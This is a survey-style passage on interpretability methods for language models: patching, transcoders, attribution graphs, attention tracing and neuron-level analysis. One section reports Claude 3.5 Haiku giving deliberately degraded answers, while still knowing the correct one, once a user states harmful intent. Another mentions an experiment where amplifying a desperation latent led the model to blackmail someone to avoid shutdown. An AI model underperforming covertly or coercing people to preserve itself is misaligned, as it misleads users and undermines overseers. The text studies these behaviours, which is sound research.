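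The researchers conclude that the mechanism already exists after pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and that later training only adjusts it. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the heads matter in the finished models. For the earlier versions, the researchers measured attention patterns but did not patch individual heads. They also tested the connection from readers to writers only in Gemma. Intervening on three random heads from the same layers reversed 10 of the changed answers, so reversing some answers does not identify a particular set of heads.

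*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a study of how models pick up a rule from examples in the prompt, uses two patching controls. One control patches the same number of random heads from outside the circuit. The other patches the circuit's own heads with activations from a prompt that has the same rule but different tokens. The original patch counts as evidence for the circuit only if it works better than both controls.

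*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) also divides reasoning into steps, and distinguishes heads by where patching them has an effect. For example, a prompt might contain the fact "Anne is kind" and several rules. If the researchers corrupt the fact, restoring a head's activation at the fact shows whether the head helps read it. Restoring it just before the model writes its next premise shows whether the head helps choose that premise. The study does the same for matching and selecting rules, and uses path patching to measure how much information passes between pairs of heads.

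Hanna and colleagues' method has become a common starting point. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to propose circuits for identifying whether a noun refers to something living, then tests whether the circuits are necessary and sufficient, outperform random edges, stay stable across samples and work on related tasks. Barez and colleagues report that a further extension of the method finds small circuits for single user queries without needing a dataset of near-identical prompts. But each of these circuits explains only one answer, and another query on the same subject may need a different circuit.

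### Assumptions behind the search

Each search starts from a narrow task. Wang and colleagues found the circuit in GPT-2 small using sentences generated from 15 templates. When a sentence repeats both names, the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", a behavior their analysis doesn't cover.

The corrupted prompt determines what a search can find. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can reveal parts that distinguish the two people, but not parts that represent a political leader or the need for a country's name, since both prompts share these. The method of corruption can also change the result. Earlier researchers studying factual recall in GPT-2 XL added random noise to the subject's embedding and found a strong peak in the effect of MLPs around layer 16. Zhang and Nanda got peaks two to five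 times as high with noise as when they swapped in another subject. They suspect noise pushes the model into states it would never normally reach.

A search also depends on the units that researchers give it. Treating a head as one node works best if the head does one thing, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists "multifunction heads", which run different algorithms in different contexts, among the types found so far. MLPs are a bigger problem. In the circuit for completing "1517 to 15", late MLPs do the comparison, but a graph with one node per MLP doesn't show how. Researchers can split an MLP into neurons or latents, but a circuit made of latents will contain any errors in the dictionary that supplied them.

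## Tracing circuits through replacement models

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model but not the computation between points, so circuits are hard to trace from one SAE's latents to another's, even though latents look like natural nodes. Suppose researchers train one SAE before an MLP and another after it. To find out how a latent in the first affects a latent in the second, they have to trace the effect through the MLP's neurons, and a single latent usually involves a great many of them, each with its own nonlinearity.

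Researchers can patch one latent and watch a later one, but the result holds only for that prompt. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a latent for Polish surnames that activates some later latent. Patching on one prompt doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether Polish surnames always do.

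### Transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the MLP with something easier to read. A transcoder is built like an SAE, but instead of rebuilding its input x, it tries to produce what the MLP would output for x. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output and zᵢ is the activation of latent i. The transcoder's latents do the MLP's work themselves, so researchers no longer need to consider the neurons. If latent i writes along the direction dᵢ, and latent j in a later layer reads along eⱼ, then i directly adds

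zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

to the input of j. The first factor depends on the prompt, while the second depends only on the weights. If the dot product is 0.6, latent i adds 1.2 when its activation is 2 and 0.3 when its activation is 0.5.

Because the second factor is fixed, researchers can list what would activate a latent without running the model on any text. For one latent in the first MLP of GPT-2 small, the tokens with the strongest direct connections included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so it probably responds to Polish and similar surnames.

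In a blind comparison on Pythia 410M, Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents, so transcoders were no harder to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues tested both tools on their sparse model of children's stories, whose true units they knew. The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower than the SAE's, and its directions were 53% more similar to the true ones. But each MLP in that model adds up a few vectors at a time by design, which is the structure that transcoders are built to fit, and an ordinary MLP may not work that way.

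### Writing to every later layer

Models often amplify the same information over several layers. When each layer has its own transcoder, this amplification appears as a long chain of near-duplicate features. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one such chain had seven steps, all about Copenhagen.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, shortened these chains with a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but has a separate output direction for the MLP at that layer and for every later MLP. The estimated output of the MLP at layer ℓ is

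ŷ_ℓ = W_1→ℓ a₁ + W_2→ℓ a₂ + … + W_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

where a₁ holds the activations of the latents that read at layer 1, and so on. On the Copenhagen prompt, latents in the first layer replaced the whole chain.

The team at Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Swapping all of a model's MLPs for the transcoder gives a replacement model. With the largest dictionary for the research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The team tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude easy cases.

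Match rates vary a lot with the model and the prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on prompts from the study's own tasks.

### Building an attribution graph

A replacement model that is wrong half the time can't explain individual answers, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it for each prompt. They build and test an attribution graph as follows:

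1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns, rescaling factors and MLP outputs.
2. Swap in the transcoder, and freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their recorded values.
3. At each layer and token position, add an error term equal to the real MLP output minus the transcoder's estimate.
4. Compute how much each active latent, input token and error term directly contributes to each later latent and to the output.
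5. Prune the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output.
6. Steer the latents that remain in the original model, and check whether the effects match the graph.

The error terms make the corrected copy reproduce the original model's output exactly, even if the latents explain little of it. With attention frozen, each latent's input is the sum of the contributions from the connections leading into it, and the only nonlinearity left is the latent's own threshold.

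For pruning, the researchers ignore signs and convert the contributions to each node into shares that add up to one. Suppose the "say Austin" latents supply half the input to the logit of "Austin". If "Texas" latents supply 40% of the input to "say Austin" and another 20% of the logit's input directly, their total influence is

0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4

By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This removes about nine in ten nodes but often leaves hundreds. They then group latents with similar roles by hand. In one prompt, for example, they grouped three latents that responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts, because only the word's first letter mattered.

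The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and some of the steering tests used to check it are too easy to pass. If node A connects directly to node B, suppressing A will almost automatically weaken B, because the test uses the same fixed connections and attention patterns as the graph. The effects further along in the graph and the change in the model's answer are the informative results.

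### Two steps from Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from these successes, so they can show that a mechanism exists in Haiku but not how common it is.

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by first identifying the state as Texas, or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both routes. Latents for Dallas fed latents for Texas, and latents for "capital" fed latents that promote the names of capitals. The Texas and capital-name latents then fed the latents that promote "Austin". The graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

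When the researchers suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas latents weakened, the capital-promoting latents hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. They then asked the same question about Oakland, found the California latents, and activated them in place of the Texas latents in the original prompt. Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer, so Haiku must be able to use the state as an intermediate step. The test doesn't show how much the direct route normally contributes.

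Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B, a much weaker model. It also had both the Texas step and direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

### Planning a rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph led back from "rabbit" to the line break before the second line, where latents for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated latents for "rabbit" and "habit". Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to select a rhyme only at the last word.

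When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they activated a latent for "green" instead, the line ended in "green". The same change had no effect at other positions. The "rabbit" latents also influenced the earlier word "like", so Haiku seems to have been writing a line that could lead up to "rabbit".

The researchers then activated latents for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Haiku ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light," it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." Haiku can evidently use such a plan in many poems, but it is less clear whether it usually makes one, because the researchers found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Haiku may not have planned, or the dictionary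 may have lacked a latent for the planned word.

### The gap left by frozen attention

Freezing the attention patterns keeps the information that heads move but leaves out why they attended where they did. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show how the heads found it, which is the main function of an induction circuit and something older methods had already explained. In multiple-choice questions, the graph also connects the letter B to the answer "B" without showing why the model picked that option.

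Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of this gap. If latents describe the residual stream at both the query and the key position, a head's match score becomes

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ Mᵢⱼ + terms for biases and errors

where aᵢ is the strength of latent i at the query position, bⱼ is the strength of latent j at the key position, and Mᵢⱼ is how strongly the head matches the two. The researchers can then list the pairs that contribute most. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph.

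This second calculation is difficult with transcoders because information can pass between two distant layers through different sequences of heads, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues therefore went back to SAEs, using one on the residual stream at every layer so that each connection spans a single layer. But the connections through MLPs then depend on the prompt again, which was the original problem with SAEs.

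In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" latents from the keys, Haiku predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". They had to do this in about 3 to 10% of all heads, probably because other heads took over when only a few were changed.

They also asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow. They had expected it to retrieve the colour of bananas and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. One group of heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and another when it didn't. The same heads behaved similarly when the question was whether 18 + 5 = 23.

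The method explains match scores, but a head's attention to one position also depends on the scores at every other position, and researchers still have to look for the important competing positions by hand. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for interpretable components directly in the space that queries and keys share. Anthropic's *HeadVis* (2026) lets researchers examine what a head does across a wide range of text, which a graph for one prompt can't show.

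### Wrong answers under harm pressure

This work on attention let researchers study a behaviour that ordinary attribution graphs would have missed. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each. Haiku answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they added a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer. Guessing would give about the same accuracy, so Haiku wasn't consistently choosing the wrong answer.

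Haiku has a latent that normally marks correct answers. When Haiku answered incorrectly, this latent was still more active on the correct answer than on the wrong one in 93% of cases, so Haiku still represented which answer was right. If a late layer had reversed the choice, the heads that select an answer would still have attended mainly to the correct one. They often didn't, so the problem had to arise in the attention itself.

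The researchers traced it to a "refuse-and-redirect" latent, which normally activates when the model refuses a harmful request and offers an alternative. On the query side, this latent interacted with harm-detecting latents in the keys and lowered the match scores. The effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of latents. The refuse-and-redirect latent's interaction with the correct-answer latent was negligible.

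Steering against the refuse-and-redirect latent brought accuracy back up to 93%. Changing only the queries of some middle-layer heads gave the same result, which is good evidence that the latent works through attention.

The role of the harm-detecting latents is less clear. Suppressing the identified latent on the correct answer did not reliably help, although strengthening it on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%. Harm detection may be spread over more latents and layers than the researchers identified. Error terms also interacted with the refusal latent in ways the researchers couldn't explain.

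The base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, got every question right even with the harmful statements. The behaviour therefore appeared during assistant training, but the mechanism could have existed earlier and only then spread to these questions.

### Predicting which latents will steer

The harm-pressure study found a latent that changed the answer, but many plausible candidates have no effect on it. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked a model for the colour of grass and found two latents that responded to the word "green" and promoted green-related tokens. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

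The two latents had different effects because they fed different later latents. The effective one fed latents for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The other fed mainly latents for colour codes in computer programs. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing this second latent changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

To rank a latent's connections, they can't rely on the fixed weights alone. Millions of latents share the residual stream, so two unrelated ones can have a large weight between them by accident, even if they are never active together. The researchers therefore used a measure from *Circuit Tracing*,

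strength of i → j = (dᵢ · eⱼ) × average(aᵢaⱼ) / average(aⱼ)

where dᵢ combines the output directions of latent i that reach latent j, aᵢ and aⱼ are the two activations, and the averages are over a large sample of text. If the two latents are never active together, the strength is zero.

The researchers put together ten groups of three to five similar latents. In each group, only one latent affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group, scoring 0 if it ranked the right one first and 1 if it ranked it last. Random guessing would average 0.5.

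| Information about each latent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it | 0.457 |
| The same, plus tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Text that activates it, plus downstream latents | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Latents are usually described from the text that activates them, but using this text was barely better than guessing. Scores were higher with downstream connections but still poor, and the sample was small, with ten groups.

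The researchers also looked at latents for desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, in a test where the model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. It normally refuses. Only one candidate latent had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than talking about it, and only that one led to blackmail when they strengthened it.

### Open replications

Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme released Circuit Tracer, an open library for making attribution graphs, and EleutherAI released another. The joint report covers graphs for Gemma 2 2B, GPT-2 and small Llama models, and its results broadly agree with Anthropic's. Cross-layer transcoders generally did better than per-layer ones, though not dramatically.

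Goodfire used a cross-layer transcoder to study how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Some latents responded only to years ending in a number close to 11 and promoted larger numbers. Others promoted large numbers regardless of the year, and one promoted even numbers after odd years, which doesn't help with the task. This looks more like a collection of rough rules than the comparison described in earlier work. Part of the difference may come from the sparsity penalty, which favours latents that respond to narrow sets of inputs.

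Training has also become more manageable. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes training a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 latents per layer, in 17 hours on one machine with eight GPUs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends attribution graphs to models that process images, and *DifFRACT* (2026) extends them to an image generator.

### Error terms and other routes

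An error term has no incoming connections, so researchers can't trace a path back past one. Ameisen and colleagues measure this problem with a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens through latents rather than from error terms. For one sentence about patents, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. When a request for malware was disguised with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't trace what led Haiku to refuse.

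Graphs also leave out inactive latents, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has latents for being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku confidently invents an answer, researchers need to know what suppressed these latents, but the graph omits them because they are inactive.

Small errors would not guarantee a correct explanation either, because a transcoder is trained to reproduce outputs and could do so through a different computation from the original model's. The Copenhagen prompt may be an example. With per-layer transcoders, latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder's simpler graph lacked this interaction, so if the original model does depend on it, that graph is wrong about how the model gets to "Denmark".

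Intervention experiments give a rough measure of how well these graphs match the original model. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first latent in the original model. When matching changes were made in the original model and the corrected replacement, their effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged over the following layers. Larger dictionaries made this slightly worse. Short stretches of a graph are therefore more reliable than long chains.

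Training the replacement to match the original's outputs more closely doesn't necessarily raise the replacement score. In the joint report's GPT-2 experiment, this training shrank the gap between the two models' predictions by about 40%, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes another proposal, to penalise a transcoder when small changes in the input affect its output differently from the real MLP's. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that replacements built from a model's own neurons stay closer to its predictions than transcoders do.

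In arithmetic, it can be hard to tell a real mechanism from an artifact of the method. In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path puts the total at roughly 92, while another computes that the last digit is 5, using latents that act like entries in an addition table. Suppressing the latents for the final 6 changed the answer to 98 but did not change the first digit, so the two paths are at least partly separate. But other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like rotation. The joint report warns that transcoders can "shatter" such shapes into many separate latents, which would make a single geometric operation look like a table.

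## Neurons and weights as the units of analysis

SAEs and transcoders only approximate a network, so they leave errors, whereas the contributions of a model's own neurons add up exactly to the MLP's output. Researchers moved away from neurons because many neurons seemed to have several unrelated meanings. In 2025 and 2026, several teams returned to neurons to check whether this was true.

The neurons they studied differ a little from the classic kind. In most recent language models, a neuron has two input directions, g and u, and its activation is

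a = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

where SiLU is a smooth function that stays close to zero for negative inputs and close to x for large positive x. The neuron then adds a times its output direction w to the residual stream. If g·h is 4 and u·h is 3, the activation is about 11.8. If u·h is −3, the activation is about −11.8, and the same neuron pushes the stream the opposite way. Researchers call these the neuron's two poles, and each pole can have its own meaning.

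### Circuits made of neurons

In November 2025 a team at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, released the work that became *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They used gradients to estimate which neurons mattered for a behaviour and found that circuits made of MLP neurons could be as small as circuits made of SAE latents. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model chose a singular or a plural verb. On questions like the one about Dallas and Austin, small sets of neurons handled the step from the city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the answer.

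These circuits need no dictionary, so researchers don't have to train one or deal with its error terms. But a circuit can be small even if its neurons are polysemantic. A neuron that responds to both plural nouns and chess openings could still work well in the verb circuit, because the test sentences contain no chess openings.

### The case against tangled neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, made the stronger claim that most neurons have a single understandable job. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay that introduced polysemantic neurons to much of the field. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he describes as a working hypothesis, he argues that he and his colleagues misread their main examples.

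The most important example was a circuit in InceptionV1. One neuron detected cars, and in the next layer the car information seemed to spread over a set of neurons that mainly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues interpreted this as superposition, in which the network stores "car" as a combination of dog neurons so that a later layer can recover it. That explanation requires a later neuron that recovers "car" from the combination, but Cammarata says there isn't one. He also says he never saw a second circuit of this kind and doesn't know of anyone who has published one.

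He also reinterprets the neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he explains that the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

Removing these examples takes away the original evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, but it doesn't show that the network's neurons are easy to understand. The researchers who first studied its last layer could interpret almost none of the neurons there. Cammarata attributes this to weak tools for examining the neurons and to design flaws that made the late layers overflow. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements, and found 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

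He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, while the large ones had separate neurons for many kinds of car. In the toy models, a network with too little space made unrelated features overlap. Most of those toy features had nothing in common, so the network had few similar features to merge, whereas real photographs contain many.

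### Recursive generalization

Some neurons still respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron keeps acquiring new uses, each related to one it already has. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last uses would call the neuron polysemantic.

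Under superposition, two features can share a neuron because they rarely occur together, so knowing one reveals almost nothing about the other. Under recursive generalization, a path should connect the two features, and the neuron should move along it from one training checkpoint to the next. Cammarata reports seeing this in neurons he followed through training. He also retrained InceptionV1 in its original, messy design and found that even the neurons that were hardest to interpret were expanding to features close to those they already detected.

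This explanation is risky because people can find a chain of associations between almost any two things. A fair test would mix pairs of uses from the same neuron with pairs from different neurons, and ask judges who don't know which is which to pick out the related ones. The order of events during training is better evidence than a connection noticed afterwards.

For language models, Cammarata gives a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of the poles do one main thing, though many also have minor, related uses. About 7% do two related things, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the other 2 to 4%. By contrast, an automated project he had started at OpenAI found in 2023 that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

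Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on several choices. Counting weaker activations in the audit makes each neuron seem to have more topics. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It also responded to texts that seemed unrelated because the researchers' tool used only the preceding words. They then noticed that the next word was often "boat". The figure also depends on whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one job or two. Cammarata therefore treats the score as a rough guide and thinks it matters more why things share a neuron.

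### Testing the descriptions

Three weeks later, a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), replaced some of these judgments with measurements. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

They first measured how many neurons the model needs at once. In each layer, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. They call this effect modest, but it can correspond to a large difference in training. Under a scaling law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, in which loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, a 2.9% higher loss corresponds to a little over half the training compute. The weak activations evidently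 contribute to the model's performance, though much less per neuron than the strong ones.

The team then asked what each neuron does when it is strongly active. They traced which earlier parts of the model activate it and which later parts use its output, and grouped cases with the same computational role into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron had a main mode for Colorado and a rare second one for tornadoes. The team accepts that some neurons really are polysemantic.

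Grouping by role is reasonable if the aim is to explain the computation, but it means that two kinds of text that look unrelated can count as one mode if the model uses the neuron in the same way for both. The finding is therefore compatible with earlier studies in which the same neurons' top examples looked like a mixture. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a neuron's activity into several meanings. Its descriptions matched the activations of neurons in three open models better than descriptions from methods that write them in a single pass.

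AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

| Test | Result | What the result is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether the neuron fires in a passage | 95% accuracy | Random text |
| Simulate its activation token by token | Recovers 73% of the damage from ablating it | The most damage that could be restored |
| Write text that activates it | Stronger activation than in any natural text | A corpus of 10 billion tokens |

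Random text provides an easy test of a description. Few random passages have anything to do with Colorado, so "places in the western United States" would probably score almost as well as "Colorado". To show that a description is precise, a test needs similar passages that don't fit it, such as passages about Utah.

The second result is more informative about the computation, because a description scores well only if it predicts activations that the rest of the model can use. If ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, and at most 0.008 of that increase can be undone, a score of 73% means that the simulated activations undo about 0.0058, or 58% of the full increase. The score also covers only text where the neuron is strongly active.

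The third test is hard to pass by accident. An agent that can write a passage that activates the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens must have understood what drives the neuron's highest activations. The test doesn't show what the neuron does at lower activations.

### Counting neurons in other models

The 2.9% figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, extended the measurement to 23 open models. The study fixed the rise in loss at 2.9%, rather than the number of neurons, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

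Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The increase was sixfold in the Qwen3 family and only 1.4-fold in Granite, over a narrower range of sizes.

The study also found that Goodfire's percentage left out part of the model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that runs on every token, and Tigges and colleagues didn't remove any of its neurons. Counting those neurons raises the share of active neurons that their procedure keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together achieves the same loss with 12%.

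In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked very selective on the tokens that the router sent them. They looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, so much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. The study didn't include this check for Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on the identity of the token.

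This is all compatible with the claim that individual neurons have clear jobs, which inneratom-ai planned to test separately. But describing the neurons still leaves much work to do. Explaining one behaviour may take only a hundred neurons, as in the verb circuit, but a full account of how the largest Gemma 3 model processes one token would have to combine hundreds of thousands.

### The dispute over what this means

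That gap helps explain why reactions to Cammarata's essay differed so much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, according to *Media Monitor*'s report on the MIT Technology Review article. He also objected that the essay makes the field look more advanced to the public than it is. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose function a person can recognise, and someone could recognise nearly every word in a long program without knowing what the program does.

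Chris Potts of Stanford University objected that the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Tigges and colleagues later published results that address the first objection better than the second. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

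The choice of text may matter too. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that a major reason for studying models' internals was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had tested. A description that predicts a neuron's activity in ordinary text could fail in those situations.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found direct evidence against using neurons as the units of analysis in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Neurons explained the network's activations less completely than principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and people found the neurons harder to interpret. This fits Cammarata's view that older designs produced messier neurons, but it suggests that clean neurons come from particular architectures and are not a general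 property of neural networks.

### Superposition in the residual stream

Most of these findings concern MLP neurons and largely do not address superposition in the residual stream. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity*, an Alignment Forum essay, gives the example of a network that represents things by composition, without a separate feature for each.

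The reverse can happen too, and Qwen3-32B may be an example. Each of its 64 layers has 25,600 neurons, which write to a stream with 5,120 dimensions. Because there are more neurons than dimensions, their output directions must overlap. If most of the neurons also have different meanings, as Cammarata's audit suggests, the stream has to carry more meanings than it has dimensions. Clean neurons would then be evidence for superposition in the stream. The argument isn't conclusive, because many neurons might write different mixtures of a smaller set of features.

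Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined these output directions with the Jacobian lens. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" when the text refers to either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by the text that activates it, but it makes the same contribution in both contexts. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time.

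They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This makes neurons in different layers easier to compare, but it also means those layers share one set of directions, which crowds the stream. The evidence against superposition is therefore strongest as an objection to its original use, explaining why neurons look polysemantic, and weak for the stream, where the case for superposition never depended on the dog neurons.

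Neurons may still be useful for practical work in either case. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that steering with neurons worked about as well as with trained methods. Neurons were better than keyword search at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Linear probes had beaten SAE latents at the same kind of task.

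### Splitting up the weights

Attention has no equivalent of MLP neurons. Rotating the space that a head's queries and keys share doesn't change any match score, so the individual coordinates of that space need not mean anything. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects researchers to end up with several different tools. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he describes MLPs as already fairly sparse and suggests parameter decomposition for attention.

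Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights, instead of its activations, into simpler parts. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues at Apollo Research introduced it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They look for components that add up to the original weights and are each as simple as possible, with the network needing only a few of them on any one input.

Take a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), and suppose the inputs are always multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1). The matrix is the sum of two simpler ones:

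| Component | Rows | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 2) and (2, 2) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) |
| Second | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) |
| Full matrix | (3, 1) and (1, 3) | (4, 4) | (2, −2) |

Each input uses all four of the original weights but needs only one component. If the inputs were (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, it would be best to split the matrix into its two columns. The right decomposition therefore depends on the data as well as the weights.

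The Apollo team's method recovered the known features of a toy model of superposition. The team also applied it to the network with 50 neurons and 100 features, but that network's targets later turned out to have been accidentally mixed, so the right answer there is less clear. The method required a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey of Goodfire addressed these problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). They split each weight matrix into many pieces of the simplest kind, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. For every input, a small network gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the piece by

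g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1, and requires the output to stay the same. A piece with g = 1 stays as it is. A piece with g = 0 can shrink by any amount, so it gets away with a low score only if the model really doesn't need it. A penalty keeps the total importance low.

Shrinking pieces by random amounts exposes mistakes that simply deleting them would miss. If one piece adds 5 to a number and another subtracts 5, deleting both changes nothing, so a method that only deletes would classify both as unimportant. Shrinking them by different amounts does change the output. In tests on toy models, the new method found the known mechanisms more reliably than the first method and could handle somewhat larger networks. The approach can therefore work when the answer is known, but toy networks have far fewer mechanisms to separate than a language model.

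### Training with few weights

Another option is to train a model whose weights are easier to read from the start, which Barez and colleagues class as interpretability by design. Korznikov and colleagues limited how many neurons could be active at once, whereas Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limited the connections. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), they trained small language models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models.

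Researchers looked for circuits in sparse and ordinary models by removing as many parts of each model as they could while it still performed a simple task well. They replaced each removed part with its average activation. At the same pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in the ordinary ones.

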